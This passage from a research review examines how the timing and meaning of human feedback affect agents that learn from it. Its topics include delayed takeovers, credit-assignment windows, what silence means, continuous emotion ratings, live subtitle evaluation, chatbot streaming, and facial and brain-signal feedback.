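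The human experts' delays were partly natural and partly a result of their instructions. The researchers gave them a target tolerance that rose as the agent improved, to imitate growing trust. The natural delays happened when experts didn't react in time, or when they saw a mistake developing and waited to see whether the agent would recover. The researchers did not compare prompt and late human takeovers.

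They did make that comparison with a simulated expert. A program supervised a simulated humanoid robot, which is too hard for people to control, and took over when the robot's actions had differed too much from the program's own. The researchers collected three sets of takeovers of equal size and trained a robot on each set to copy the expert's actions.

| Delay of the takeovers | Average reward |
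|---|---|
| Low | 4,165 |
| Average | 3,714 |
| High | 3,343 |

When takeovers came late, the robot earned about 20% less reward and failed early about three times as often. Learning from Delayed Intervention, also given late takeovers, earned a reward of 3,863, recovering a little over 60% of the loss. A version that ignored the timing of takeovers and learned costs only from the errors added to the expert's actions earned 3,587, so nearly half of the recovery may not come from modeling the delay.

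### Do people really respond to accumulated trouble?

The simulated expert follows the threshold rule because the researchers programmed it to. Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-OIL*, studied when real people take over. Eight people supervised a simulated robot arm while it learned three tasks. The researchers trained a separate program to judge the robot's behavior by estimating how promising each state and action was.

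People tended to take over after the robot's recent progress had stalled or reversed. Its latest action was about as good just before a takeover as at other times. Teegavarapu and colleagues tried windows of 1 to 32 steps, and nine steps predicted takeovers best.

On data held back for testing, a rule based on this progress predicted 61% of the moments when people intervened, compared with 45% for a rule based on the latest action. Most of both rules' predictions were false alarms. The share that were right was 17.5% for the progress rule, 11.4% for the latest-action rule and 8.4% for random guessing.

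This result supports the idea that a takeover refers to a stretch of behavior, which counts against any method that attributes it only to the last action. But participants were asked to intervene when the robot was failing or making too little progress, so the result may partly reflect their instructions. Progress is also different from accumulated error. If a robot makes a mistake and recovers within nine steps, it has no net loss of progress, but the threshold rule still counts the mistake until it leaves the window.

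The robot study also casts doubt on the assumption in Learning from Delayed Intervention that everything the expert does after taking over is free of error. In the study, 30% of takeovers moved the robot further from its goal, and depending on the participant, the person's action was better than the robot's only 52% to 70% of the time. However, the participants were steering a robot arm with a special mouse, which is harder than driving a simulated car with two controls.

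Teegavarapu and colleagues give a bonus to the actions people take during a takeover instead of assigning blame for it. Their method keeps the bonus from spreading to earlier steps, because ordinary reinforcement learning would pass some of it back and so reward the robot for getting into trouble. With four people supervising, this method beat one that penalized the steps before each takeover. It doesn't require an estimate of how late the person was, but it also doesn't identify which earlier action started the problem.

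### Recordings and pauses

Another option is to remove the time pressure. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi describe a method that pauses the agent at every time step until the person has had time to respond, which makes a delay model unnecessary because the person judges one action at a time. In *Learning Shaping Strategies in Human-in-the-loop Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a key press slows the game to a speed that people can follow, and the computer repeats the person's last feedback while it still applies.

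A recording offers the same possibility without slowing the agent. An expert who replayed the drifting car's run could mark the step where the drift began, which neither the takeover nor the four-level rating records. At 30 seconds per takeover, however, reviewing the 2,200 highway takeovers would take about 18 hours.

The delay remains if the evaluator watches a recording that keeps playing. In *Feedback Manipulation Regularization*, Poole and Lee (2026) had a person watch replays of an agent moving around a room and press keys to approve or disapprove. The agent was supposed to reach a goal by following the right-hand wall and then the bottom one. Poole and Lee applied each press to the preceding 600 milliseconds, as TAMER does with a live agent.

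The training method lowers the probability of actions the person disapproved of. After one "bad" press, it divides the action's probability by ten and then rescales all the probabilities to sum to one, so an action the agent would have chosen half the time gets a target probability of about 9%. When presses come in quick succession, their windows overlap, and actions in the overlap get a stronger penalty.

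Poole and Lee then used the same person's key presses with three different windows, which few others have done. The agent learned from 10 good demonstrations and 50 bad ones, and the person had rated only the bad ones.

| Window before each key press | Reached the goal | Time steps in forbidden areas |
|---|---|---|
| No feedback used | 59% | 24% |
| 0.3 seconds | 69% | 12% |
| 0.6 seconds | 71% | 10% |
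| 1 second | 76% | 12% |

Every window worked much better than no feedback, and the differences between windows were small and inconsistent. With only five training runs for each window, those differences could be due to chance. An agent that walks the wrong way usually does so for more than a second, so neighboring steps are alike and the exact window matters little.

The feedback was also of limited use in this task. Agents that copied the ten good demonstrations, and never saw the bad ones or the key presses, reached the goal 85% of the time. Poole and Lee report much larger benefits in some walking and swimming tasks, but a program gave the feedback in those tasks at exactly the right steps, so the results don't test the effect of human delay.

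### Which trials varied the delay

| Trial | Evaluator | Varied the delay itself | Varied the assumption about timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DQN-TAMER*, maze | Program | Yes, with and without delay | No |
| Zhang and colleagues | 50 people | No | No |
| Ji and Chen | The same people's recorded ratings | No | No |
| *Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions*, humanoid | Program | Yes, three levels | No |
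| The same paper, driving | People | Raised the target during training, without a comparison | Yes, experts' own ratings of lateness or rougher labels |
| Teegavarapu and colleagues | 8 people | No | Yes, 1 to 32 steps, to predict takeovers |
| Poole and Lee, navigation | 1 person | No | Yes, three windows |

The only trials that compared different delays used programs as evaluators. The same comparison would be easy to make with people, because software could delay each key press by half a second. An even easier test would use the ratings from the 50 GUIDE participants. Someone could shift the ratings by different amounts, from zero to three seconds, retrain the model that imitates each person, and see which shift gives the best predictions of that person's later ratings.

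## User studies of feedback aimed at the next action or the whole policy

A test of that kind would measure how long people take to react to something the agent has already done. To detect feedback that people give in advance, such as pressing "good" while a robot is still reaching for the right cup, it would also need to include negative shifts, which match a rating to what happens next. TAMER and COACH match feedback only to earlier actions, so they would credit that press to the wrong action even with a perfect model of the feedback delay.

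People can also judge the last action against how the agent used to behave, or choose feedback for what they think it will teach the agent. In several experiments on this, the agent waits for feedback after every step, so slow reactions can't explain the results.

### Praise for the next action

In *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006) had 18 people train a virtual robot named Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie could move around a small kitchen, pick things up, put them down and use one thing on another. People sent positive or negative messages by dragging the mouse up or down, and could click on an object to make the message about it. The instructions called all of this feedback and said that people could not tell Sophie what to do. The learning algorithm ignored which object they clicked, but the researchers used the clicks to see what people meant.

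Object messages that judged the past would have been about the object Sophie had just used, but for eight of the 18 people, fewer than half were. The researchers also looked at moments when Sophie was facing the shelf and the bowl or tray there was empty, because praise for the bowl or tray was then almost certainly a suggestion. Fifteen people gave such praise. In interviews, many said they had used object messages to point out what Sophie should use next.

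If Sophie has just put the eggs back on the shelf by mistake and the person praises the bowl to suggest picking it up, the algorithm rewards putting the eggs back. All but one participant still managed to teach the task, so misdirected praise didn't prevent learning in this game.

Being able to click on an object may have encouraged people to give guidance, which might be rarer and would be much harder to detect with two plain keys. Many people stopped sending object messages during the session after noticing that they had no special effect, and some may have kept giving guidance through general praise, where nobody could tell it apart from feedback.

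### Buttons for intentions

Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012), in *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, tried to use people's habit of giving feedback on intended actions. They compare it to shouting at a child who is walking towards a dangerous street. The child hasn't done anything harmful yet, so the shout is about what the child seems to intend.

They had Nexi, the robot from their other TAMER work, say its next planned action ("left", "right" and so on) while it was still carrying out the current one. The evaluator had four buttons, two for approving or disapproving of the current action and two for the announced one. Because people also respond late to announcements, the program used a second credit window for them, which worked like TAMER's window for completed actions. Feedback on an announcement became a label for the planned action in the state the program predicted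 the robot would be in when it took that action. Both kinds of label trained the same model.

The robot could learn to avoid an action without ever taking it. This might save time, because Nexi lost a lot of time getting back to where it had been before a bad move. But this was a prototype, and Knox and colleagues had planned but not yet run experiments comparing training with and without the extra buttons. Four buttons and a running commentary also give the evaluator more to attend to. The researchers hoped to replace the commentary with movements of the eyes, head and torso, and to tell the two kinds of feedback apart by tone of voice.

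There is some evidence that a separate channel for encouragement helps. *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* (Cederborg, Grover and colleagues, 2015) cites a 2008 study by Thomaz and Breazeal in which a button just for encouragement made people less likely to use the feedback channel to motivate the learner, and the learner did better.

### Treats as signals

An owner who gives a dog a biscuit when it walks towards the house may expect the dog to want more biscuits, or to understand that it is going the right way. These expectations call for different feedback, and *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) describes a task designed to distinguish them.

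The task takes place on a three-by-three grid. A virtual dog starts in the bottom left corner and should follow a path up the left side and along the top to a house in the top right corner, avoiding the other four tiles, which are garden. Suppose the owner gives +0.5 for each correct step and for leaving the garden, and −0.5 for each wrong step. The dog could walk up, up and right along the path, then down, down and left through the garden to where it started. Each lap would earn four rewards and two punishments, for a net reward of 1. A dog that maximized its total reward would keep circling and never reach the house, but one that treated each response as "right" or "wrong" would learn the route.

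In the first experiment, 39 people each saw 24 different dogs take one step and responded on a scale from a mild shock (−1) to a few treats (+1). The responses to the six steps of the loop added up to +1.20 on average. The researchers also asked what dogs would prefer, for instance whether two scoldings followed by four praises were better than nothing. Based on people's own answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one profitable loop. The result was nearly the same in a second group of 80 people, half of whom could give only physical rewards and punishments and half of whom could use only words.

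People also differed in what they judged. Fifteen of the 39 rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 mostly judged the tile the dog had stepped onto, so they rewarded the dog for being on the path even when it was walking away from the house. An algorithm that took their praise as approval of the step would learn to walk away from the house. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), which first reported this experiment, found only one person whose feedback suited a learner that maximizes reward.

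Three further experiments, with 180 people each, tested whether people would remove the loops once they saw a learner exploit them. Participants trained programs that actually learned from their feedback. Some of the programs maximized reward, and others treated feedback as evidence of which actions were correct. The researchers had checked with simulated teachers that every type could learn the task from suitable feedback. In the first experiment, people taught all the programs to stay on the path, but only the ones that treated feedback as evidence reliably learned to enter the house. People didn't reduce their rewards for the programs that were circling to collect them.

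Ho and colleagues conclude that people use reward and punishment to communicate. Their experiments are strong evidence about which kind of learner can make sense of human feedback, but weaker evidence about what people intended, because someone who meant the treats as incentives might also have failed to work out why the dog kept circling.

### The same step, praised and punished

MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether feedback on an action depends on the agent's current policy. They asked people online to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow tile as fast as possible without crossing green ones. They told each person that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this. A bad dog walked straight through the green tiles, an alright dog took a detour around them, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The dog behaved as described for two rounds. In the third round every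 dog took the detour, so everyone judged the same first step. Participants gave feedback after each step on a scale from −50 to 50.

| Earlier behavior | Average feedback on the same step | What a comparison with the current policy predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | Positive |
| Alright | −18.3 | Zero |
| Good | −10.8 | Negative |

The predictions come from the advantage function, on which COACH is based:

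A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Q(s, a) is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy, and V(s) is the return it can expect if it follows that policy from s onward. The action's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). Suppose three actions are worth 1, 2 and 3. The middle action has an advantage of about +1 for an agent that nearly always takes the worst action, about −1 for one that nearly always takes the best, and zero for one that always takes the middle action.

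The change of sign between the bad dogs and the good ones fits the theory but is a problem for TAMER, which assumes that an action in a given state always deserves the same feedback. If TAMER received +9.8 and −10.8 for the same step, its estimate would settle near −0.5 and it would learn almost nothing from either.

Advantage doesn't explain the feedback for the alright dogs. Their first step was what they always did, so its advantage was zero, yet they got the lowest average, although the difference from the good dogs was not statistically significant. People seem to have marked the step down for not being the fastest route, unless it clearly improved on the dog's earlier behavior.

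Ho and colleagues found something similar over a longer period. In one experiment, 41 people trained a dog that, unknown to them, followed a script and performed perfectly for seven days in a row. If their feedback had reflected advantage, praise for correct steps should have faded to nothing. It did fade, but after the seven perfect days it still averaged 0.43, close to the 0.5 that stood for "good dog".

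### Telling the readings apart

Suppose a robot arm is moving towards the wrong cup when the evaluator presses "bad". The press could mean at least four things, and each predicts a different pattern of behaviour.

| What the press may be | What it is about here | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| A label for a past action | The movement so far | People judge the same movement the same way, whatever the robot used to do or does next |
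| A comment on an intention | Grasping the wrong cup, which hasn't happened yet | People press less often when they can't tell where the arm is going |
| A comparison with the current policy | Doing worse than usual | People who have seen the robot do worse press "good" for the same movement |
| A message to a learner | What the robot should do in future | People press differently if they believe that the robot can't learn |

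The experiment with the dog and the detour tested the third reading, and *How humans teach agents* (Knox, Glass and colleagues, 2012) tested the last. The researchers had students give feedback to a program playing Tetris. They told 27 students that the program was learning from them and 30 that they were critiquing a recording, though the program was learning from both groups. The researchers thought that students who knew they were teaching might make less effort once the program played well enough, or might pay closer attention than the critics. But the two groups gave feedback about equally often and produced equally good players, and a statistical comparison favored "no difference" by more than four to one on both measures.

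So feedback doesn't seem to depend much on whether anyone is learning from it, at least in a game where each move is easy to judge separately. This is consistent with Ho and colleagues, because a critic also says which moves are right and wrong. But it suggests people weren't tailoring their feedback to a pupil, which fits their failure to adjust when the virtual dogs went in circles.

None of these studies hid the agent's next move, which would be the most direct test of the second reading. In a simple version, the robot would announce its next action to half of the evaluators and say nothing to the rest. It would then sometimes take a different action from the one it announced. If the feedback matched the announced action rather than the actual one, people were judging the intention.

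### What silence means

Silence may mean that the evaluator is satisfied, distracted or indifferent. MacGlashan and colleagues note that in earlier studies people gave less feedback as training went on. This could be because people compare each action with the agent's usual behavior and have less to say once that behavior is good, or because they get tired.

The decline isn't universal. Thomaz and colleagues expected it, but the number of messages people sent per action rose over the first three quarters of the session. Several people explained that they had realized their feedback was working.

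In a second Tetris experiment, Knox and colleagues tried to reverse the decline in people's feedback by making the program play worse when they stopped responding. The program measured how often the person had recently given feedback, giving the most weight to the last few moves. After a long run of feedback, a single move without any lowered the measure from 1 to 0.2. The lower the measure, the more likely the program was to choose a placement it rated as bad. A second group trained programs that made bad moves just as much, but in response to someone else's silences, and a third group trained programs that always chose the placement they rated highest.

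Among all participants analyzed, the three groups gave feedback about equally often, and neither kind of misbehaving program learned to play as well. The researchers nevertheless conclude that misbehavior draws more feedback. They base this on the participants whose programs eventually played well. Only ten of these were in the group whose silence triggered the bad moves, and even in this subset the difference was not significant at the usual threshold. A stronger result would still not have shown what silence means, since a bad move would prompt feedback both from evaluators who were silent because they were satisfied and from those who had stopped paying attention.

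Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, treat silence as evidence whose meaning depends on the evaluator's habits. In their model, the evaluator first decides whether an action was correct, and gets this wrong with probability ε. They then stay silent with probability μ₊ if they thought it was correct and μ₋ if they thought it was incorrect. That gives:

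P(silence | correct) = (1 − ε)μ₊ + εμ₋

P(silence | incorrect) = εμ₊ + (1 − ε)μ₋

The meaning of silence also depends on how often the agent is already right. The table shows this for an error rate of 5%. People who mostly reward are silent after 10% of the actions they think correct and 90% of those they think incorrect. These percentages are reversed for people who mostly punish, and people who do both are silent 10% of the time in both cases.

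| Evaluator | Chance that a silent response followed a correct action, if the agent is right half the time | The same, if the agent is right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly rewards | 14% | 59% |
| Rewards and punishes | 50% | 90% |
| Mostly punishes | 86% | 98% |
| Has stopped watching | 50% | 90% |

Loftin and colleagues had people train a virtual dog to chase away rats that came from different sides of the screen. In 227 sessions, volunteers mostly rewarded the dog in 125, used both reward and punishment in 93, mostly punished in six, and rarely responded in three. But some of the volunteers came from dog-training groups, where the standard advice is to reward good behavior and ignore bad. Paid online workers training the same dog used both kinds of feedback in 85% of sessions and mostly reward in 14%. A fixed rule that silence means "wrong" would therefore suit many of the volunteers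 but few of the paid workers.

The researchers solved this by having the program infer each person's habits during training. Once explicit feedback has shown which way the dog should run for some of the rats, the program can check whether the person tends to stay silent after right or wrong moves for those rats, and interpret silence about the other rats the same way. This program learned the whole task more often and in fewer steps than a version that ignored silence. Only 26 people completed training in that study, and they were the group with the most dog trainers, so their silence was unusually informative.

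The method assumes that people's habits stay the same. In the first volunteer study, people kept to one strategy in about 85% of sessions, but in 7% they mostly gave rewards at first and later punished mistakes as well. If they changed because the dog had learned the task, the meaning of their silence would have changed at that point too.

Cederborg and colleagues had 26 volunteers judge videos of a Pac-Man character that stood still for a moment after each action. The volunteers were silent 30% of the time. A program trained on their judgments learned better when it took silence to mean "good" than when it took it to mean "bad". This held even for volunteers who had been told that silence would count as a sign that Pac-Man could have done better. The result seems at first to contradict the idea that silence often means "wrong".

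A likely reason, the researchers point out, is that the play in the videos was much better than random. A program that treated every action as good, whatever people pressed, did better than one that treated every action as bad. As the table shows, when an agent is right most of the time, silence usually follows a correct action even if the evaluator mostly rewards. So the results may reflect the quality of the play more than what people meant by their silence.

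Telling people what silence will mean could make their feedback worse. The researchers told half of the volunteers that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it hadn't made a mistake. On one board, programs trained on these volunteers' feedback scored 371 on average, compared with 413 when volunteers had no instructions about silence and 354 when programs received no feedback. The new instructions also asked people to press "correct" only when they were sure the action was the best one, so the program may have missed many useful approvals.

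Delay also makes silence harder to interpret. One of Loftin and colleagues' participants complained of mistiming rewards and punishments, and the researchers' model does not account for such errors. A new rat appeared every two seconds, so if a person pressed too late, the program would count the press as a judgment of the dog's next move and record silence for the move the person had meant to judge.

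## Ratings and reactions recorded while a video, voice or text is still playing

A mistimed judgment is hard to spot in a log of separate key presses but easier to spot in continuous ratings, because researchers can compare the whole rating curve with the recording. Emotion researchers have used continuous ratings for years. Their annotators watch or listen to someone talking and move a cursor to show how calm or excited the person seems (arousal), or how negative or positive (valence). Sethu, Mower Provost and colleagues note in their 2019 review, *The Ambiguous World of Emotion Representation*, that the cursor can lag more than three seconds behind the emotion.

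### Estimating the lag from the ratings

The usual way to estimate the lag is to try different shifts and keep the one that fits best. Suppose a speaker shouts during the third and fourth seconds of a recording, and an annotator's arousal rating is high during the fifth and sixth. Moving the rating back by two seconds lines up both seconds of high rating with the shouting, while moving it back by one or three lines up only one, so the best shift is two seconds.

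Real speech is less clear-cut, so researchers need a way to measure how well the ratings line up with the recording. Mariooryad and Busso chose the time shift that gave the highest mutual information, a measure of how much you can learn about the rating at one moment from the recording at another. Emotion recognition was about 7% more accurate, in relative terms, with the shifted labels than with uncorrected ones.

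Another measure is the concordance correlation coefficient. The researcher trains a program to predict the ratings from the shifted recording, then compares the predictions with the actual ratings:

CCC = 2σ_xy / (σ_x² + σ_y² + (μ_x − μ_y)²)

Here x is the actual rating, y is the prediction, σ_xy is their covariance, σ_x² and σ_y² are their variances, and μ_x and μ_y are their averages. A value of 1 means the curves are identical, and 0 means they are uncorrelated. If a prediction has the right shape and average but only half the range of the actual ratings, its ordinary correlation is 1 but its concordance is 0.8.

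Khorram, McInnis and Mower Provost (2019), in *Jointly Aligning and Predicting Continuous Emotion Annotations*, tried shifts from 0 to 6 seconds in steps of 0.4, training a small neural network on the sound for each shift. They used two collections of recorded conversations, one in French and one in German. Concordance improved up to a shift of 2.4 seconds for arousal and 2 seconds for valence, though anything from 2 to 3.2 seconds worked equally well for valence. An earlier system by Huang and colleagues, which used several kinds of input, had worked best with shifts of 4 seconds for arousal and 2 for valence.

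These lags are at least ten times as long as the reaction time for a simple key press in a laboratory, and similar to the constant shifts of 1 and 2 seconds in GUIDE.

However, the best-fitting shift measures reaction time only indirectly. Nobody knows exactly when the speaker's emotion changed, and annotators may wait until they are sure before moving the cursor. The shift also depends on what the program can detect. If annotators respond to the last word of a joke, but the program detects only a tone of voice that brightened a second earlier, the estimated lag will include that extra second. So the difference between 2.4 and 4 seconds for arousal doesn't show that one group of annotators was slower.

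Even well-aligned ratings give only a rough idea of when something happened. Khorram and colleagues found that removing fluctuations faster than one cycle every two seconds barely changed the rating curves, lowering concordance by less than 1%. The simulated car takes about thirteen actions in two seconds, so a curve this smooth couldn't show which of them an evaluator disliked.

### One delay or several

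Trying every shift separately is slow, and it gives the same delay for a laugh as for a quiet remark. Khorram and colleagues therefore built a network that learns the delays itself:

1. From the sound, it makes several predictions of the rating, each with a weight for how well it applies at that moment.
2. It delays each prediction and its weight by a separate, learned amount.
3. It averages the delayed predictions according to their weights.

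They first allowed it only one delay and trained it twenty times for each combination of collection and quality rated, each time starting the delay at a random value between 0 and 20 seconds. The learned delay ended up between 1.5 and 3.5 seconds in 45% to 80% of runs, and the researchers think the other runs got stuck on poorer solutions. When they started from negative delays, which would mean the rating came before the speech, the delays tended to become positive. This supports their view that the delays reflect people's reactions.

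The network needed at least 8 different delays for arousal and 16 for valence to get its best results. In the German conversations, allowing delays of up to 7.5 seconds still improved its predictions. For laughter, allowing delays above 2.5 seconds for arousal or 1.5 seconds for valence made the predictions considerably worse. Khorram and colleagues suggest that people recognize the emotion in laughter sooner, which fits the laboratory finding that clear evidence leads to faster decisions.

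This doesn't necessarily mean that annotators have sixteen different reaction times. Each added delay comes with its own prediction of the rating, so a network with more delays can fit the data better for other reasons. A speaker who was furious seven seconds ago is also probably still angry, so older speech would help predict the rating even if annotators responded instantly.

Vargas-Quiros, Cabrera-Quiros and colleagues (2022) report in *Impact of annotation modality on label quality and model performance* that Mariooryad and Busso found that shifting all ratings in time by one constant usually worked as well as their own method. A constant shift is therefore a reasonable starting point, though it is likely too long for events that people recognize quickly, such as laughter.

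These estimates also don't show how much the lag varies between people. In both collections that Khorram and colleagues used, six annotators rated the recordings and the organizers merged their curves into one. If two annotators lag by 1.5 and 3.5 seconds, a sudden burst of anger appears in their average as two half-size rises, two seconds apart, and no single shift can line up both rises with the burst.

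### Planting clips with known start times

Vargas-Quiros and colleagues measured each annotator's delay separately. They recruited 48 annotators online to watch or listen to clips, about seven seconds long, from a networking event and hold down a key whenever they thought a particular person was laughing. Some clips had only sound, some only video, and some both. Every annotator's set included the same six calibration clips, in which the researchers had marked exactly when the laughter began and ended. The researchers averaged each annotator's delay on these six clips and used the average to correct the rest of that person's labels.

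The correction matters because the laughs were short, lasting 1.14 seconds on average. If an annotator presses and releases the key half a second late, the key is down for 0.64 seconds of an average laugh. The laugh and the label together cover 1.64 seconds, so they overlap for 39% of that time. With a delay of 1.14 seconds, they wouldn't overlap at all.

Six clips give a fairly rough estimate of a person's average delay. If their delays typically vary by 0.3 seconds around that average, an estimate from six clips will typically be off by about 0.12 seconds, and one from the two clips in a single format, such as sound only, by about 0.21 seconds. Annotators also agreed less about when laughs ended than about when they began, probably because a laugh often blends into speech, so the same correction may work better for key presses than for releases.

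Correcting for timing cannot recover laughs that annotators missed. Annotators with only sound caught 94% of the laughs in reference labels based on both sound and video, while those with only video caught 70%. They were most likely to miss the mild ones. An evaluator watching a silent video of a robot could similarly miss a grinding motor.

Planted clips could also be useful for feedback on AI agents. Before a session, an evaluator could watch recordings in which a robot drops a cup or takes a wrong turn at a known moment. The clips would need to include both subtle and obvious faults, since people take longer to react to subtle ones. Surprise could also slow reactions. Green estimated that it roughly doubles the time drivers take to brake. In the laughter study, about 70% of the clips probably contained a laugh, so annotators were expecting one, whereas someone supervising a mostly reliable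 robot might not be expecting a fault.

### Rating live subtitles

People rating streamed language also have to keep up with the words. The closest well-studied task to rating a chatbot as it writes is rating live translation. In *Continuous Rating as Reliable Human Evaluation of Simultaneous Speech Translation* (Javorský, Macháček and Bojar, 2022), 32 Czech speakers followed German recordings with machine-translated subtitles. While watching, they pressed one of four buttons, from "I do not understand at all" to "good". The researchers suggested pressing every 5 to 10 seconds, or whenever their opinion changed.

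The subtitles appeared at 10 to 25 characters a second, so at the suggested pace 50 to 250 characters went by between presses. That could be anything from a short phrase to a few sentences, and a single press doesn't show which part the person disliked.

People also missed much of what they were rating, and they couldn't object to mistranslations they hadn't noticed. After each recording, they answered factual questions about it. In the first group of 14 people, those who saw the subtitles live in the best layout answered 33% correctly. People who could look through the finished translation while answering got 59%, so the text contained much information that live viewers didn't take in or couldn't remember.

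The pilot study, *Comprehension of Subtitles from Re-Translating Simultaneous Speech Translation* (2022), compared these answers with the button presses from when the speaker gave the information needed for each question. The ratings were related to whether judges later answered correctly among the four who knew some German, but not among the ten with little or no German. The researchers' explanation is that these ten couldn't tell whether the translation was accurate, so they rated how fluent and readable it was. Four people are too few to settle the matter, but the larger study also concluded that the ratings are reliable only from judges who know at least some of the source language.

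The translation appears after the speaker has said the words, and the judge then has to read it and decide what to press, so a press may be about an earlier sentence than the one being spoken. Comparing presses with the speech at the same moment could therefore have hidden part of the link between ratings and understanding.

Live subtitles can change before the evaluator responds. The system revised its translation as it heard more, and unfinished sentences changed several times a second. Most words (90%) reached their final form within 3 seconds of translation, but 1% took more than 7 seconds. An evaluator might press "worse" because of a wrong word that the system has already replaced. In a log of the final subtitles, the bad rating would then appear next to a good translation. To identify what the evaluator was reacting to, researchers would need to save every version of the subtitles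 and the time it was on screen.

Researchers don't need to match ratings to specific words if they only want to compare systems. *Evaluating the IWSLT2023 Speech Translation Tasks* (2024) describes a competition in which German speakers fluent in English listened to English talks and continuously rated the German translation as it grew. A rating that came a few seconds late made little difference because they were evaluating whole talks, but the delay would be a problem if someone used the same ratings to train a system to avoid particular errors.

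### When a chatbot writes faster than people read

There is little direct evidence about which words people are reacting to when they rate or stop a chatbot's answer as it appears. Assuming that they are reacting to the newest words could cause a much larger error than the same assumption would with a video, because a reader can fall far behind the newest text, while a viewer sees each frame as it plays.

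Suppose a chatbot produces 50 tokens a second and a person reads 5. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, the person reads 225 words a minute, an ordinary pace for silent reading. The subtitle speeds above include this pace, since they range from roughly 2.5 to 6 tokens a second at four characters a token.

Suppose that after 10 seconds, 500 tokens are on the screen and the person has read 50. If they press "stop" at that moment and an algorithm attributes the stop to the newest text, it misses by about 450 tokens and penalizes words the person hasn't read yet.

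Reaction time adds very little to this. If the chatbot writes g tokens a second, the person reads r tokens a second, and they press t seconds into the answer after a reaction time of d seconds, then:

error = (g − r) · t + r · d

With a reaction time of one second, the second part is only 5 tokens. The table compares the results when the algorithm assigns blame to the newest text with those when it first goes back one second to allow for the reaction time.

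| Time of the press | Newest token | Token the person reacted to | Error without correction | Error after going back one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 100 | 5 | 95 tokens | 45 tokens |
| 10 seconds | 500 | 45 | 455 tokens | 405 tokens |
| 20 seconds | 1,000 | 95 | 905 tokens | 855 tokens |

A correction that works for video removes only a small part of the error for text that is still being generated. The gap between what has been generated and what the person has read grows until the answer is complete, then shrinks as the reader catches up. If the answer is 500 tokens long, a person who clicks "bad" after a minute has read to about token 300.

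Estimating where the person is in the text would be much better. Suppose the algorithm assumes the person reads 5 tokens a second, but they read 4. If they press at 10 seconds, the algorithm would pick token 45 when it should pick token 36, an error of 9 tokens rather than more than 450.

This estimate fails if the person skims, skips a block of code or jumps to the newest paragraph. The scroll position can rule out text that was off the screen, and eye tracking can further narrow down what the person was reading. The interface could also show the text at reading speed, but a 500-token answer would then take 100 seconds to appear. The simplest solution may be to let people tap the words they object to.

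A person who presses "stop" may not be complaining. They may have found the fact they needed in the second sentence, or realized that they had asked the wrong question. An algorithm that treated every stop as disapproval would penalize some good answers for giving people what they needed early.

Spoken answers largely avoid the reading problem, since a listener hears each word as the assistant says it. At the 0.3 seconds per word that Hsu and colleagues assumed, a one-second delay covers only about three words. But the software may generate the rest of the answer before playing it, so the log should record when each word was played as well as when the model produced it.

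### Facial reactions

Some systems try to learn from people's spontaneous reactions. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi drive around a grid. The taxi earned $6 for each passenger it picked up, and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers' pay depended on its earnings. The researchers told the viewers only that they were recording their reactions for research, and did not ask them to teach the taxi.

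Two of the researchers, who could not see what the taxi was doing, marked when gestures such as frowns, nods and smiles began. Frowns tended to follow bad events and nods good ones, most often about 1.5 seconds later. Across all gestures, reactions were likely to begin anywhere from 2.8 seconds before an event to 3.6 seconds after it.

The early reactions may have been anticipation, since viewers could see the taxi heading for a parked car. Some may also have been late reactions to the previous event. When the researchers trained a neural network to predict rewards from faces, they tried including reactions from before each event, but the best version they found used only reactions from the event onward.

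Smiles were common but did not reliably indicate good or bad events. This is a problem for systems such as *DQN-TAMER* that count a happy face as approval, though people may smile more deliberately when they know they are teaching.

The viewers' faces carried some information about the rewards, but it was hard to read. Six of the researchers each watched recordings of the viewers, with the objects in the game disguised, and tried to rank the three kinds of object by reward. On a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking and random guessing averages 0, the best score was 0.57 and the average was 0.21. Only one person did clearly better than chance. The trained network also did better than chance on recordings it had not seen.

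Cui and colleagues then let the taxi learn live from the faces of ten new people. In nine of the ten sessions it earned more than a taxi moving at random. In seven, the reward ranking with the highest final probability was one that would lead to the best behavior.

Matching a reaction to its target is unusually easy in the taxi task, because only three kinds of event change the score and the timing of each is known. The researchers also filmed the faces of people watching a real robot arm sort cans into a recycling bin, and used the network to score those reactions. Here people may be reacting to a whole movement, such as reaching for the wrong object. The time window from the taxi game was too short for these longer actions, so the researchers averaged each person's scores over the robot's entire run. When they pooled the scores from all viewers, the ranking of the eight robot movements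 agreed well with the actual rewards (0.70 on the same scale). But an average over a whole run can't show which part of the movement people disliked.

The viewers sat in a separate room and had only the agent to watch. At home, someone might frown at a text message while a robot vacuum is cleaning well.

### Brain responses to errors

According to the review by Poole and Lee, the brain's typical response to a perceived error is over within about half a second, long before most frowns begin.

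The signal is noisy, however. Poole and Lee illustrate its two peaks with an average of 185 recordings from one person, but a system that learns from live feedback has to recognize the pattern in a single recording, where other brain activity can obscure it.

Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, tested whether such imperfect signals are still good enough for learning. Kim used existing recordings of 12 people who had watched a real robot behave in unexpected ways. A program learned to estimate the probability that a person had just seen an error, and was right about 70% to 90% of the time for most people. A simulated robot arm then learned to pick up a can and move it past obstacles. The reward from the brain signal was:

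reward = 1 − probability of an error response

A response that looked 80% likely to be an error gave a reward of 0.2. Kim combined this reward with the task's own rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

| What the robot learned from | Success rate late in training |
|---|---|
| Task success and collisions only | 0% |
| The same, plus brain signals | 39% |
| The same, plus detailed rewards for following a good path | 54% |

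Brain signals helped considerably, even though the program often misread them. Kim calls the result comparable to learning from the detailed rewards. Success rates varied widely between runs, but a difference of 15 percentage points is still substantial.

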